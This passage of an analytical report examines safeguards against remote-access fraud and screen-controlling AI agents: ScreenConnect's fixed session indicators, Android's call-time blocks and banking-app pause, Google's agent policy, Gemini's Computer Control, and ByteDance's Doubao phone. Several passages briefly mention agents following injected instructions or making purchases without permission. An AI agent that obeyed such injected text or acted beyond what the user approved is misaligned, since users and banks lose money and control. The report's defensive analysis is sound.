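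The organisation decides which staff have that permission and how much they can do. For example, it might let junior technicians view a screen but allow only senior ones to take control. Each person sees the other's full name, job title, company and verified web domain. Microsoft keeps a record of who helped whom, and on which device, for 30 days. Quick Assist leaves less evidence, though perhaps more than Microsoft's documentation suggests. TrustedSec's *Slamming the Door on Quick Assist Tech Support Scams and Abuse* reports that newer versions leave entries in the Windows event log.

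TrustedSec, a security company that investigates such intrusions, also recommends Remote Help, or removing Quick Assist altogether where support staff don't need it. It warns organisations not to "rely on users to always make the right call", which seems right given how easily callers persuaded employees to ignore the warnings in Teams. A rule that both people must belong to the same organisation works even when the caller has completely convinced the employee.

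The rule also creates problems for legitimate support. Many companies outsource their helpdesk to technicians who work in a different tenant. Microsoft suggests giving these technicians computers or remote desktops that belong to the customer's tenant. The organisation must also buy a licence for every employee who gives or receives help.

Switching to Remote Help doesn't remove Quick Assist, so the organisation has to uninstall it or block the web address it connects to. Microsoft warns that blocking the address will also disrupt Remote Help. Even without Quick Assist, attackers can use other tools. Microsoft's *Impersonating IT support* (2026) describes callers who got control through the screen-sharing feature in Teams. It advises organisations to accept Teams contacts only from trusted domains, limit which support tools can run, and agree on a phrase that real helpdesk staff will use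 to identify themselves.

These measures do little for people at home. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide confirms that Remote Help cannot connect to anyone outside the organisation, so it can't replace Quick Assist for someone helping a parent or friend. Home users still depend on the tick box and on Microsoft recognising the fraudster.

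## ScreenConnect: session indicators that cannot be hidden

Quick Assist ends a session when Microsoft suspects fraud. In 2025, ConnectWise, the American company behind the remote access tool ScreenConnect, instead stopped customers from hiding the signs that a session is running, so that the person at the computer has a chance of noticing an intruder. Many customers had hidden those signs for legitimate reasons, and they were furious.

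ScreenConnect mostly serves IT departments and managed service providers, companies that look after other firms' computers under contract. They often use unattended access, which lets a technician connect at any time without approval from anyone at the computer. This requires installing a small program, called the client, on each machine. Cal Poly, a Californian university, has the client on all its state-owned computers, including those in classrooms and labs, according to its page *Using ScreenConnect for Remote Support*.

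With unattended access, unlike Quick Assist, an indicator may be the only thing that tells the person at the computer about a session.

### Disguised installers

Customers could put their own logo on ScreenConnect, rename its files and switch off its notices, and criminals used the same settings. *ConnectUnwise* (Go and Hahn, 2025) describes a wave of abuse that began around March 2025. In one case, a phishing email offered a large document, but the button to view it downloaded a copy of ScreenConnect that connected to the criminals. The victim later described fake Windows update screens and a mouse that moved by itself; nothing else on the screen revealed the connection.

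Go and Hahn, who work for the security firm G DATA, examined several such copies. In some, the criminals made the program look like a Windows update and added a message telling the victim not to turn off the computer, probably to keep the connection open. They also used Google Chrome's icon and disabled the notices that would have revealed the session.

Attackers disguised other copies as everyday files. Huntress' *Rogue RMMs* lists party invitations, overdue invoices and US Social Security statements among the disguises the security firm saw in 2025. At one retailer, several employees downloaded a fake statement, some more than once.

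An indicator is more likely to help these victims than those of the AnyDesk frauds, who already knew that somebody was connected. Someone who thinks she opened an invitation doesn't expect anyone to be connected to her computer, so a banner showing a session would surprise her.

### Why Windows trusted them

The disguised copies also carried ConnectWise's genuine digital signature. A software company signs its programs with a certificate from a certificate authority, which checks the company's identity. Windows uses the signature to identify the publisher and to detect later changes to the program. If the authority revokes the certificate, Windows and antivirus software may warn about the program or block it.

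ConnectWise kept each customer's settings, including the address of the server to contact, in a part of the installer that the signature didn't cover. This let it adapt one signed program for every customer. But Windows also treated a copy set up for a criminal's server as being as trustworthy as any other. In May 2025 most antivirus products still failed to detect the malicious copies, according to Go and Hahn.

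Other companies store data in the same place, for example to count downloads. Go and Hahn consider that harmless because it doesn't change what the program does, but they call ConnectWise's use of it "clearly dangerous". ConnectWise nearly agreed, telling customers in a note quoted by The Hacker News that the practice could create "an insecure design pattern by today's security standards". The company maintains that nobody found a vulnerability in the underlying code, which may be true, since the criminals used the customisation features much as ConnectWise had built them.

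### The changes of June and July 2025

ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect Certificate Updates* (2025) says a certificate authority revoked one of the company's certificates on 3 June. Three days later, ConnectWise received confirmation that the way it stored settings no longer met the authority's standards. Reports from the time put the revocation slightly later. Cybersecurity Help's *ConnectWise rotates digital certificates due to security risks* identifies the authority as DigiCert and says it first planned to revoke the certificates on 10 June. Help Net Security's *Connectwise is rotating code signing certificates. What happened?* reports that the deadline then moved to 13 June. DigiCert may have revoked several certificates in turn, or ConnectWise may be giving the date of the decision to revoke.

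ConnectWise updated the cloud servers it ran for customers. Customers with their own servers had to install the new version, 25.4, on those servers and on every computer they managed. One of them complained in the ScreenConnect forum thread *Where the heck is the 25.4 on-prem installer?* that there were 36 hours left and still nothing to install. Another customer, Andrew Saucci, expected to lose between a third and a half of his connections, partly because many of the computers were switched off.

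Between 14 and 21 June, ConnectWise moved the settings out of the signed installer and into separate files. By 7 July, customers who ran their own servers had to sign their clients with their own certificates.

A ConnectWise employee explained on the forum that if every installation uses the same certificate, it is hard to block the malicious ones without affecting the legitimate ones. He believed this was a big part of the reason for the latest revocation. If each customer signs with its own certificate, an authority can revoke a criminal's without affecting other customers. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain*, by a former Microsoft manager who oversaw the company's code-signing system, likewise recommends that whoever controls how a customised program behaves should sign it.

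Customers had little time to comply. Andrew, in *OnPrem Signing Certificate*, wrote that he had six days to find a certificate. Another customer was told that the identity check alone could take two to six working days. People quoted certificate prices from about $300 to $600 a year. Some customers also objected to putting their names on a program they couldn't inspect. They argued that if an attacker slipped malicious code into a ConnectWise update, the infected clients would carry the customer's signature. The employee accepted that this added a risk but thought it very small.

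### What ConnectWise removed

The product team at ScreenConnect (2025) explained in August which settings it had taken away:

| What customers could no longer do | Why they had done it | ConnectWise's reason for stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tray icon, the connection banner or the pop-up message on connecting | To fix machines without disturbing anyone, or to clear clutter from the screen | An intruder could connect without the user's knowledge |
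| Change the logos, or the background of the web page where users join a session | To show their own brand | Criminals could impersonate a legitimate business |
| Rename the downloaded files | To reassure users with a familiar name | Criminals could pass the program off as another file or document |

The tray icon is the small picture beside the Windows clock. In *System Tray Icon*, ConnectWise's Sean White wrote that he had often seen attackers trick someone into installing the client, then hide the icon or replace it with one from a brand the victim trusted. This explains why ConnectWise prevents anyone from changing the logo as well as from hiding the icon. If attackers could still choose the logo, they might reassure the victim with the logo of her own IT provider.

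### The customers' objections

Most of the evidence of customers' reactions comes from ScreenConnect's forum, where unhappy customers had the most reason to post. The posts can't show how common their problems were, but many of the problems were real.

Some complaints concerned machines with nobody to inform. Eddie, who runs his own ScreenConnect server, saw no point in a banner telling him he was connected to his own computers (*These misnamed "security" changes are killing us*). *Restore the ability to hide the connection banner and system tray icon* describes a customer's use of hidden sessions for maintenance, silent updates and classroom technology. Technicians at a company that maintains video equipment for funerals sometimes had to connect during a service, and the banner would have appeared in the broadcast to the family (*We need the option to remove the "Your computer is being controlled*).

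Others argued that the people concerned had already agreed. Eddie's customers either asked him for a code to start a session or signed a contract allowing unattended access. His staff also knew when they were connected. This is a good argument when the owner of a small firm both signs the contract and uses the computer. It is weaker in a large company, where an employee may know nothing about a contract her employer signed. One customer in the funeral thread complained that his clients' IT staff could no longer monitor workers "stealthily", as his contracts promised. ConnectWise couldn't restore that ability without also restoring a way to watch people who haven't agreed.

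The notices were also a nuisance. Eddie counted a banner, a tray icon, a message on the locked screen and another message whenever someone connected or disconnected. Technicians had to drag the banner aside to reach browser tabs, and one team found that it interfered with Teams meeting controls. A provider with more than a thousand users worried that they would open a chat from the tray icon and get angry when nobody replied. People can also start to ignore constant notices, just as they can start to ignore an AI agent's repeated requests for approval.

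Several customers wanted ConnectWise to verify customers' identities instead. *PLEASE allow us to hide "controlled by" banner* suggests letting users hide the banner once they prove they are legitimate. This would hinder a criminal who opens an account under a false name. It wouldn't stop one who takes over a genuine customer's account or server, and Huntress frequently sees attackers use remote access software that is already on a victim's machine. A fixed indicator can still alert someone in those cases.

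### What ConnectWise gave back

ConnectWise soon began to compromise. After White agreed that the pop-up messages were disrupting and confusing users, version 25.7 let customers control them again. In that version, ConnectWise also tried to hide the banner from technicians while keeping it visible to the person at the computer. ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect 25.7* records that the company withdrew this change for more testing, and its *ScreenConnect 25.9* lists the change again.

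ConnectWise made the larger concessions in *ScreenConnect 26.2* (2026), first released on 31 March, which redesigned the banner and added a "Dismiss" button. It isn't clear from the release notes whether the remote operator can press the button. If so, a criminal could remove the banner before the victim returned to her desk. The same version lets customers decide for each session whether the person at the computer must consent.

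A month later, ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect 26.3* (2026) removed the banner from computers running Windows Server. This resolves Eddie's complaint if his servers run Windows Server, and it gives criminals little help because victims at home rarely use that system. The exception depends on the computer's operating system, so a criminal can't turn it on in the settings. It would not help the funeral company if its equipment runs an ordinary version of Windows. The update also translated the banner into four languages, so some people who don't read English can understand the warning.

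ConnectWise has also restored some branding. Its *ScreenConnect 26.4* (2026) includes a new way to customise the background of the page where users join a session. But White said the company had no plans to let customers hide the tray icon, and its *ScreenConnect 26.6* lists no such option.

The icon is less intrusive than the banner but easier to miss. It stays in place between sessions, so users can learn from it that ScreenConnect is installed. This is useful to someone who never knowingly installed it, but only if they notice the icon among the others and wonder what it is.

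### The certificate authority's power

TalkTalk tried to stop fraud by blocking TeamViewer on its own network. DigiCert had more leverage because ConnectWise needed certificates that Windows would trust. According to The Hacker News, ConnectWise said it was speeding up improvements to its certificates and security that it had already planned. Within about five weeks, it had redesigned its installer and required customers who ran their own servers to sign their client software.

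Certificate authorities had also been under pressure to act. *Code Signing Revocation Requirements Updated* (Morton, 2023) reports that the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that writes their rules, had adopted stricter requirements for revoking certificates used to sign suspect code.

Saucci questioned whether these companies were competent to judge software, and objected that they could disable working programs while being "answerable to no one". Another customer replied that certificate authorities only verify identities. DigiCert seems to have done more here, since ConnectWise had to change how its installer stored settings. The demand was reasonable because criminals were already using the design, but Saucci had a point about the deadline, since customers had days to update computers that might be switched off for weeks.

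Revocation was also imprecise and uneven in its effects. It affected only Windows clients. One customer reported in Andrew's thread that all his sites had stopped working, while Saucci found that his outdated clients kept connecting and updating.

A certificate authority can make a company change how it builds and signs a program, but there is no sign that DigiCert also required ConnectWise to show users fixed session indicators. Its known objection concerned the settings in the installer, and several customers pointed out that a web page's background had nothing to do with signing. White called the tray icon "a deliberate decision from a product standpoint".

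### Customers who kept the old version

ConnectWise can update the servers it runs, but customers who run their own can decline the update. One such customer, Mike Petry, wrote in eNet's thread *What was the then current stable when Connectwise ran into the certificate* that he still used version 25.4, with his own icon and no banners or pop-ups. He managed his clients' security software, so he could set it to allow the old version.

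Other users described going back to version 25.4 in *I regret updating to the new version*, arguing that the whole purpose of running their own server was to have control. They may miss later security fixes by staying on that version. A company that releases an AI agent for people to run on their own machines would have the same difficulty enforcing a new indicator.

Criminals can keep an old version too, but its certificate has been revoked and, unlike Petry, they can't set up an exception in a victim's security software before they have access to the computer. Petry reported that security software had blocked intruders who tried to install another copy of ScreenConnect on a client's machine.

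Criminals can get around this by using a certificate in another company's name. Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (2026) describes fake Teams, Zoom and Google Meet installers that were signed with a TrustConnect Software certificate and then installed ScreenConnect. ConnectWise had fixed its own logos and file names, but the criminals disguised a separate program.

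### Did abuse fall?

No published figures show that ConnectWise's changes reduced abuse. On 30 June 2025, Go and Hahn added a note to their report saying that criminals were still abusing ScreenConnect's new installers. Huntress saw an increase in compromised ScreenConnect installations at the end of September, after ConnectWise had removed the settings. ScreenConnect accounted for 74.5% of the abuse Huntress observed among the most abused remote access tools. Without a comparable share for the months before June, we can't tell from this figure whether the changes had any effect.

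The annual figures look worse. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) says that abuse of remote monitoring and management tools, the category that includes ScreenConnect, rose 277% in a year. According to Channel Dive (2026), the underlying share of incidents rose from 7% in 2024 to a quarter in 2025, based on data from more than 230,000 Huntress customers. But these figures combine many tools and cover all of 2025, including the five months before ConnectWise changed anything. A rise elsewhere could therefore hide a fall in ScreenConnect abuse in the second half of the year.

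Counting incidents would also miss part of an indicator's purpose. The tray icon may help a victim notice an intruder sooner and disconnect before losing anything, even though it doesn't keep the intruder out. To measure this, ConnectWise would need to know how long intruders stayed connected before and after the change, and it has published no such figures.

Any benefit would also depend on the intruder continuing to use ScreenConnect. One customer who disliked the banner spent half a day setting up a free alternative that doesn't show one, then used his existing ScreenConnect connections to install it on all his clients' computers. An intruder with the same access could do that too.

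## Android's limits on screen control and its pause before banking apps

ConnectWise could change only its own product, but Google can restrict many remote access tools and agents on Android phones because they need the operating system's permission to see or control the screen. Since 2024, Google has used Android to block some installations, refuse some permissions during phone calls, and delay people who open a banking app while a stranger can see their screen. In 2026, it also tightened its rules for AI agents and gave its own agent, Gemini, a separate way to operate apps.

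### What an accessibility service can do

Android normally stops apps from reading or controlling each other, so a game can't read a bank balance or press Send in a banking app. An accessibility service can do both. Android gives it the text and buttons on the screen, and the service can press, scroll or type for the user. Screen readers use this access to read labels aloud to blind people, and other tools let people who can't use a touchscreen control the phone with a switch or their voice. According to heise online's *Android 17*, password managers such as Bitwarden also use it to find the boxes in a login form.

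Paganini (2026) explains in *Advanced Protection Mode in Android 17 prevents apps from misusing Accessibility Services* that criminals use the same access to spy on people, steal data and control their devices. Once a victim has granted the permission, a malicious app can open the banking app and fill in a transfer by itself. The bank sees a transfer from the customer's usual phone, just as it sees the customer's usual laptop during a remote session.

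An AI agent also needs to see the screen and act on it. In 2025 Google demonstrated a prototype that found a document online, scrolled through it for a detail and then searched YouTube for related videos. The prototype used existing parts of Android, with screen recording to see the screen and the accessibility interface to send taps, according to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025). So a legitimate agent and a thief's app may request the same permission, and Android can't tell them apart from the request alone.

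### Blocking the installation

In February 2024 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024) announced a trial with Google of a new check in Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner. The check applies when someone tries to install an app from a browser, a messaging app or a file manager, which Google calls "Internet sideloading". Play Protect reads the list of permissions the app declares and blocks the installation if it finds any of these four:

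- reading text messages
- receiving text messages
- reading notifications
- using the accessibility service

The permissions for messages and notifications can give a fraudster the one-time codes that banks send, and the accessibility permission lets him watch the screen. Play Protect shows the user an explanation of the block. A caller can persuade a victim to ignore a warning, but to get past the block he would first have to persuade the victim to turn Play Protect off.

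Google chose to check sideloaded apps because they accounted for over 95% of installations of the major fraud malware that exploits these permissions. That is a good reason to check them, but the figure doesn't measure what share of sideloaded apps with these permissions are fraudulent. A developer who offers an honest messaging app on his own website could face the same block. He would then have to change the app's permissions or appeal, according to *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India* (Liderman, 2024).

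By 3 October 2024, the trial had blocked nearly 900,000 high-risk installations in Singapore, according to Liderman. Singapore has about six million people, so this is roughly one block for every seven residents in well under a year. Many people probably tried more than once, and some of the apps may have been harmless. By then Google had started similar trials in Thailand and Brazil, and India was next. Google reports that in 2025 the protection reached 185 markets and more than 2.8 billion devices, and blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps. These attempts involved 872,000 different apps, an average of about 300 attempts per app.

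Like Microsoft's count for Quick Assist, these figures show blocks, not losses prevented. Google calls the apps "high-risk" because of what their permissions allow, and it doesn't appear to have published how many were fraudulent. A check on sideloaded apps also wouldn't have stopped the AnyDesk fraud in India, because those victims used an official app store.

### Refusing changes during a call

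A fraudster on the phone can ask the victim to turn off protections that would stop the scam. In May 2025 Google announced that Android would block certain changes while the user is on a call with someone outside their contacts. *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) lists three of these blocks, and *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports a fourth, which covers a settings menu for programmers.

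| What Android refuses during the call | What a fraudster could gain from it | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off Play Protect | A chance to install an app that Play Protect would have blocked | May 2025 |
| Installing an app from a browser or messaging app for the first time | An app on the phone that Google may not have vetted | May 2025 |
| Granting accessibility permission | Control of the phone and a view of banking details | May 2025 |
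| Turning on developer options | Changes to security settings that make the phone easier to get into | December 2026 |

The Play Protect rule works on phones with Android 6 or later, but the rules on installation and accessibility require Android 16, so people with older phones get less protection. People who have sideloaded an app before presumably get less protection too, since the installation rule covers only the first time.

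These protections don't depend on the victim recognising the fraud. But a caller could get around them by telling her to hang up, change the setting and wait for him to ring back. She would have to find the right menu alone, and would have a few minutes to wonder why her bank wants this. Google has published no figures on how often Android refuses such a change or what happens afterwards.

The rules also treat a saved number as safe, which a criminal can exploit by faking the caller ID of someone in the victim's contacts. Google has added two checks for this. One detects calls that impersonate a contact and has flagged more than a million suspected fakes since June 2026, according to Sharma. The other is for calls that seem to come from a bank. If the customer has signed in to a participating bank's app, Android checks with the app whether the bank is calling, and ends the call if it isn't.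 Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) names Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first to take part.

### The 30-second pause

A scam victim can open her own banking app while sharing her screen without installing anything suspicious or changing a setting. In 2025, Google began testing a warning for this situation in Britain with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. The warning appears if a customer opens a participating app while sharing her screen on a call with a number that isn't in her contacts. She can end the call and stop sharing with one tap, but to continue she has to wait 30 seconds, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. Google says the wait helps break the "spell" of a caller who has made the matter seem urgent.

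If a bank showed a warning every time its app opened, a customer who checked her balance daily would dismiss it 365 times a year and barely notice it on the day a fraudster called. AnyDesk's scam warning had this problem. Google's warning appears only when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number. People often do each of these things, but they rarely have an honest reason to do all three at once, so most customers will probably never see the warning unless a fraudster calls.

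Because the combination is so rare, Google can also make the interruption longer. A 30-second wait at every login would annoy millions of people. Limited to these conditions, the wait might occasionally delay a man by half a minute when his daughter calls from a new number to help him pay a bill. Wrongly blocking an app installation does more harm, since the user may have to do without the app.

The warning is also well timed, because it appears when the victim opens the banking app, shortly before any money can move. The caller can't shorten the 30-second pause, though he can still use it to reassure her.

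### What the trials found

In December 2025 Google said the British trial had helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It called the trial a success, extended the protection to most major British banks, and said trials had also begun in Brazil and India. This seems to be the only result Google has published. The result doesn't include how many people saw the warning, how many waited and carried on, or how many of those lost money.

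"Thousands" could still be a meaningful number. UK Finance counted 18,435 impersonation cases in 2025, excluding those involving fake police or bank staff, so preventing even two or three thousand similar frauds would be a considerable achievement. But some of the callers may have been honest, and some victims may have answered when the fraudster rang back. We also can't tell from the trial whether people hung up because of the wait or because of the message. When Kleidermacher announced the trial in May 2025, he described the warning and the one-tap exit but no pause.

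The American trial began in December 2025 with JPMorganChase, Cash App and other financial apps. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) could report only the British figure at the launch, and Google doesn't appear to have released American results since. The banks could supply better evidence, because they know which customers reported fraud and which kind of phone they used. A bank could compare its Android customers' losses before and after the launch, using its iPhone customers as a control group.

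The warning appears only in participating apps, so a victim can avoid it by using the bank's website. Google has partly addressed this gap. Android already blanked out login fields and payment screens in some apps during screen sharing, and in October 2026 Google began extending this to Chrome and to web pages shown inside other apps, on phones with Android 15 or later (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). The fraudster can no longer read the password as it is typed, but can still tell the victim what to enter.

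These safeguards do little against an agent that makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. The pause requires a phone call, which an agent working alone doesn't make. A bank that wanted a similar pause for agents would need different triggers, such as a new payee and evidence that software is operating the app.

### Google's rule for AI agents

Google restricts agents mainly through its app store terms. Since 28 January 2026, its policy has explicitly prohibited apps from using the accessibility interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google calls this a clarification of existing rules. In its *Preview* of the change, the company argues that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

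Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* still allows simple automation, in which an app follows a fixed script written by a person, such as "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". The policy would allow an app that silences the phone whenever a calendar event starts, but not an agent that receives the instruction "order my usual groceries" and works out the steps itself.

This rule is an odd way to separate safe apps from dangerous ones, because a thief's app can also follow a fixed script, such as copying the password when the banking app opens. But the rule does offer predictability. Google's reviewers can read a script and judge it before the app goes on sale, but they can't foresee everything a model might do on somebody's phone or rule out that a page the agent reads will contain an injected instruction.

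The store's rules don't apply to a developer who offers an agent on their own website. But if the agent declares the accessibility permission, Play Protect's fraud check should block people from installing it through a browser. Google designed that check to stop criminals, but together with the store's rules it leaves an independent agent with very few ways onto an ordinary user's phone.

Android 17 goes further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional mode for journalists, politicians and others who expect attacks. According to Google, this mode removes accessibility access from every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. Organisations can now impose the mode on phones they manage. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced in December that users can also pause it for three hours. The pause is convenient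 for someone who briefly needs a blocked feature, but a fraudulent caller could also persuade a user to turn it on, unless Android prevents this during calls.

### How Gemini operates apps

Gemini operates other apps through Computer Control, a new system Google built, rather than through the accessibility interface. Computer Control opens the app in a virtual window on the phone, separate from what the user sees. The user can do something else meanwhile, or open the window to watch and take over. The model runs on Google's cloud servers, which send the phone instructions on where to scroll, tap and type, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*.

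Computer Control can confine an agent to the app it is automating, whereas an accessibility service can follow the user from app to app. Android Authority found in Android's code that an app can ask the user for Computer Control access only if its digital certificate is on an approved list. According to 9to5Google, when the permission first appeared in a test version of Android, only the Google app was on the list, and the default setting was to ask every time.

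Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes how Gemini handles a request such as a ride to the airport. Gemini may ask for details and show a plan for approval, then work through the ride app in the background. It may stop and ask the user to take control for a password, a payment or a new account. It is meant to ask for confirmation before sending a message or changing a delivery address, and it usually leaves the user to place the order. A notification lets the user stop the task at any time.

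The feature started with food, grocery and ride apps on a few recent Pixel and Samsung phones, so it is poorly suited to stealing from bank accounts. Google still warns that Gemini might buy something without permission or obey an instruction hidden in an app, and it tells users that they are responsible for the result. Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection, but the feature's appeal is that it works in the background.

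### Developers and disabled users

In 2017 Google had already told developers whose apps used the accessibility interface for purposes other than helping people with disabilities to change the apps or leave the store. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* named the password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker among the apps using it. Under the 2026 policy, a tool like Tasker can continue as long as it sticks to fixed rules. But Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that automation tools, launchers and customisation apps that rely on the interface lose functions when Advanced Protection is on. An earlier Android Authority article considered this "a fair trade" for people who need that level of protection. That seems right while the mode is optional, but employees don't get to choose if their company imposes it.

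On paper, disabled people keep their access, because Google lets verified accessibility tools act autonomously if this serves their main purpose of helping people with disabilities. So an agent designed for people who can't use a touchscreen could qualify. But Google specifically excludes general voice assistants from this exception, even those that would sometimes help users with motor impairments.

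Public objections from disabled users are hard to find, but the exclusion could hurt some of them. A woman with a severe tremor may want the same capable assistant as everyone else, not a specialist app from a small company that has to pay for its own model. Many products help disabled people without being designed mainly for them. But if Google admitted every assistant that might help a disabled person, the exception would cover nearly all assistants, and a fraudster could describe his app as a disability aid.

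The block during calls may also affect the people the interface was meant for. A blind man might call a charity's helpline to set up a new screen reader, and Android would refuse the permission because the helpline isn't in his contacts. He could save the number first or finish the setup after hanging up, but both are harder for someone who can't yet use the phone. A list of verified helplines, similar to the check for bank calls, might solve this.

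### The European Union's objection

Competitors' main complaint is that Google has stopped their agents from using the accessibility route and kept the replacement for Gemini. The European Commission largely agreed. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to open screen automation and ten other Android features to competing AI services. It issued the order under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own products. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, and only Gemini could carry out tasks such as ordering a meal through a delivery app. Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027.

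Google argues that opening screen automation to any app would be "a gift to scammers", who already trick vulnerable people into handing over access. It also quotes Ashwini Rao, head of the company Eydle, who warns that people will tire of approving one step after another. Apple (2026) told the Commission that the draft measures would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Apple has its own interest in the matter, since the Commission has imposed similar obligations on the iPhone.

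The Commission's final decision lets Google restrict screen automation to assistants that meet privacy and security standards, with independent bodies involved in certifying them. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* complains that outside apps will get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now carry out. Certification weakens this objection because it could be just as strict as that vetting, depending on terms that Google itself will draft by February 2027.

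The risk from deceived users is harder to dismiss. Fraudsters don't need their own certified app if they can persuade a victim to install someone else's and give it instructions. They could try this with Gemini today, but each additional assistant gives them another set of safeguards to test, and they'll choose the weakest. That is a reason to require every agent to hand control back to the user for passwords and payments, as Gemini does, but not a reason to allow only one agent.

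Critics on the other side think the Commission gave Google too much control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that Google will help decide which of its competitors qualify. One possible condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which outsiders can't easily test. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. The analysis compares this power to that of Play Protect, which has sometimes disabled harmless apps. A mistaken suspension would shut down a competitor's product for all its users at once.

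The Commission requires Google to decide on each application within four weeks and bars it from burdening competitors with extra prompts or complicated settings that Gemini's users don't face. A fair test of the certification terms would be whether Gemini meets them too.

Until those terms take effect, phone makers have more freedom than app developers. They can build an agent into their own version of Android and give it INJECT_EVENTS, a system permission for sending taps to other apps. The Doubao phone in China used this permission.

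## The Doubao phone: an agent with system-level control meets China's banking apps

On 1 December 2025, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with an agent that could operate nearly every app on it. Within a week, WeChat had logged some of the phone's owners out, two of China's largest banks had told customers to switch the agent off, and ByteDance had withdrawn it from banking and payment apps. ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a second phone and a procedure that let apps refuse the agent, and more than 150 apps refused it.

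### What INJECT_EVENTS allows

Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the first phone, the Nubia M153, cost 3,499 yuan ($495). ByteDance and ZTE sold it only to developers and people in the industry. Its agent, the Doubao Mobile Assistant, takes a spoken request and works across several apps to make a booking, place an order or reply to a message.

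ZTE gave the assistant INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that phone makers normally keep for their own system software. A program with this permission can send taps, swipes and keystrokes to whichever app is open, as if the user had made them. The permission covers only input, so the assistant presumably uses other system privileges to see the screen. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that the assistant sends a picture of the screen at each step to ByteDance's servers, where a model works out what to press next.

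By contrast, any downloaded app can ask to run as an accessibility service, which the user can allow in the phone's settings. Users can't grant INJECT_EVENTS, because Android reserves it for software that carries the phone maker's digital signature. ByteDance therefore needed ZTE as a partner.

This clearly improves security, because a fraudster can't talk a victim into giving the permission to a malicious app. The fraudster would have to find a flaw in the assistant or mislead it with prompt injection. In February 2026, according to DoNews' *豆包手机助手*, ByteDance dismissed reports of a security flaw as malicious and exaggerated but said it had strengthened its protections.

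But banks lose a warning sign. A banking app can check which accessibility services are running on an Android phone and refuse to continue if it finds one the bank doesn't trust. The Doubao assistant doesn't need to appear among those services because it is part of the phone's system software.

### The first week

The trouble began with WeChat, which people in China use for payments and bookings as well as messages. On 3 December, owners of the phone reported that WeChat had logged them out after the assistant tried to use it, and had shown a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had done nothing specific and that the users might have set off its existing security checks. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank used pop-ups in their apps to tell customers to disable the assistant before continuing.

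Two days later, ByteDance temporarily suspended the assistant's ability to operate banking and online payment apps, according to PANews' *Doubao Mobile issued a statement regarding adjustments* (2025). It called this a precaution and said it hoped to agree on clear rules with the companies concerned. DoNews reports that ByteDance also restricted the agent in some games.

Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported on 6 December that the shopping app Taobao and three other Alibaba apps were also blocking logins from the phone, even when its owner opened them by hand. Alibaba's payment app, Alipay, blocked the phone too, according to Sacks.

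Taobao's measure was much blunter than the banks'. Bank customers could switch the assistant off and carry on, but Taobao falsely blocked logins by people who had bought the phone and never used the agent.

### What the banks could see

A bank gets much the same evidence from the Doubao phone as from a laptop with an agent on it. Sacks writes that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Yet the two banks' apps evidently detected the agent, since they displayed a warning about it. An app could probably tell that the agent was active, but not whether the agent or the user had pressed a particular button. If so, the bank can't single out the agent's payments for an extra check, and must either let everything through or make the customer turn the agent off.

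A manager at a city bank in eastern China later explained why his bank had refused the agent, according to FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026). He worried about the safety of customers' money and who would be liable for a mistake. He also pointed out that a screenshot of a banking app can capture anything else on the screen, such as a pop-up message or part of a private chat.

Something similar had already alarmed some owners of the first phone. In a video that spread widely in China, a user found a bank balance visible on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. ByteDance said it didn't store screen content in the cloud for training, and an industry expert cited by Sacks said the servers processed the screen images without keeping them. Sacks doesn't establish what happened, but both statements could be true if the assistant's written answer included the balance and synced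 to the other devices with the rest of the conversation.

ByteDance's main defence was that the user had agreed. The Doubao team said the assistant could use INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's authorisation, and that the user had to start each operation and could interrupt it. The team also said the assistant left payments and identity checks to the user.

The user's consent doesn't help the bank resolve a disputed transfer. The customer may have made it, the agent may have made it by mistake, or a fraudster may have told the agent to make it, and the bank's records may look the same in all three cases. The promise about payments is more useful, because a person has to enter a password or show her face before money moves. But the bank has to rely on ByteDance's agent to recognise every payment screen and stop there.

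### Traffic, data and deposits

Defenders of the phone thought the apps were protecting their income. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". The business writer 刘 (2026) explains in *Meta和豆包手机，都在解决一个世界性难题* that shoppers open Taobao or the delivery app Meituan first, and the platform earns commission or advertising fees by steering them to a seller. If a shopper instead asks an agent to find the cheapest rice cooker, the agent chooses the platform and has no reason to look at the adverts.

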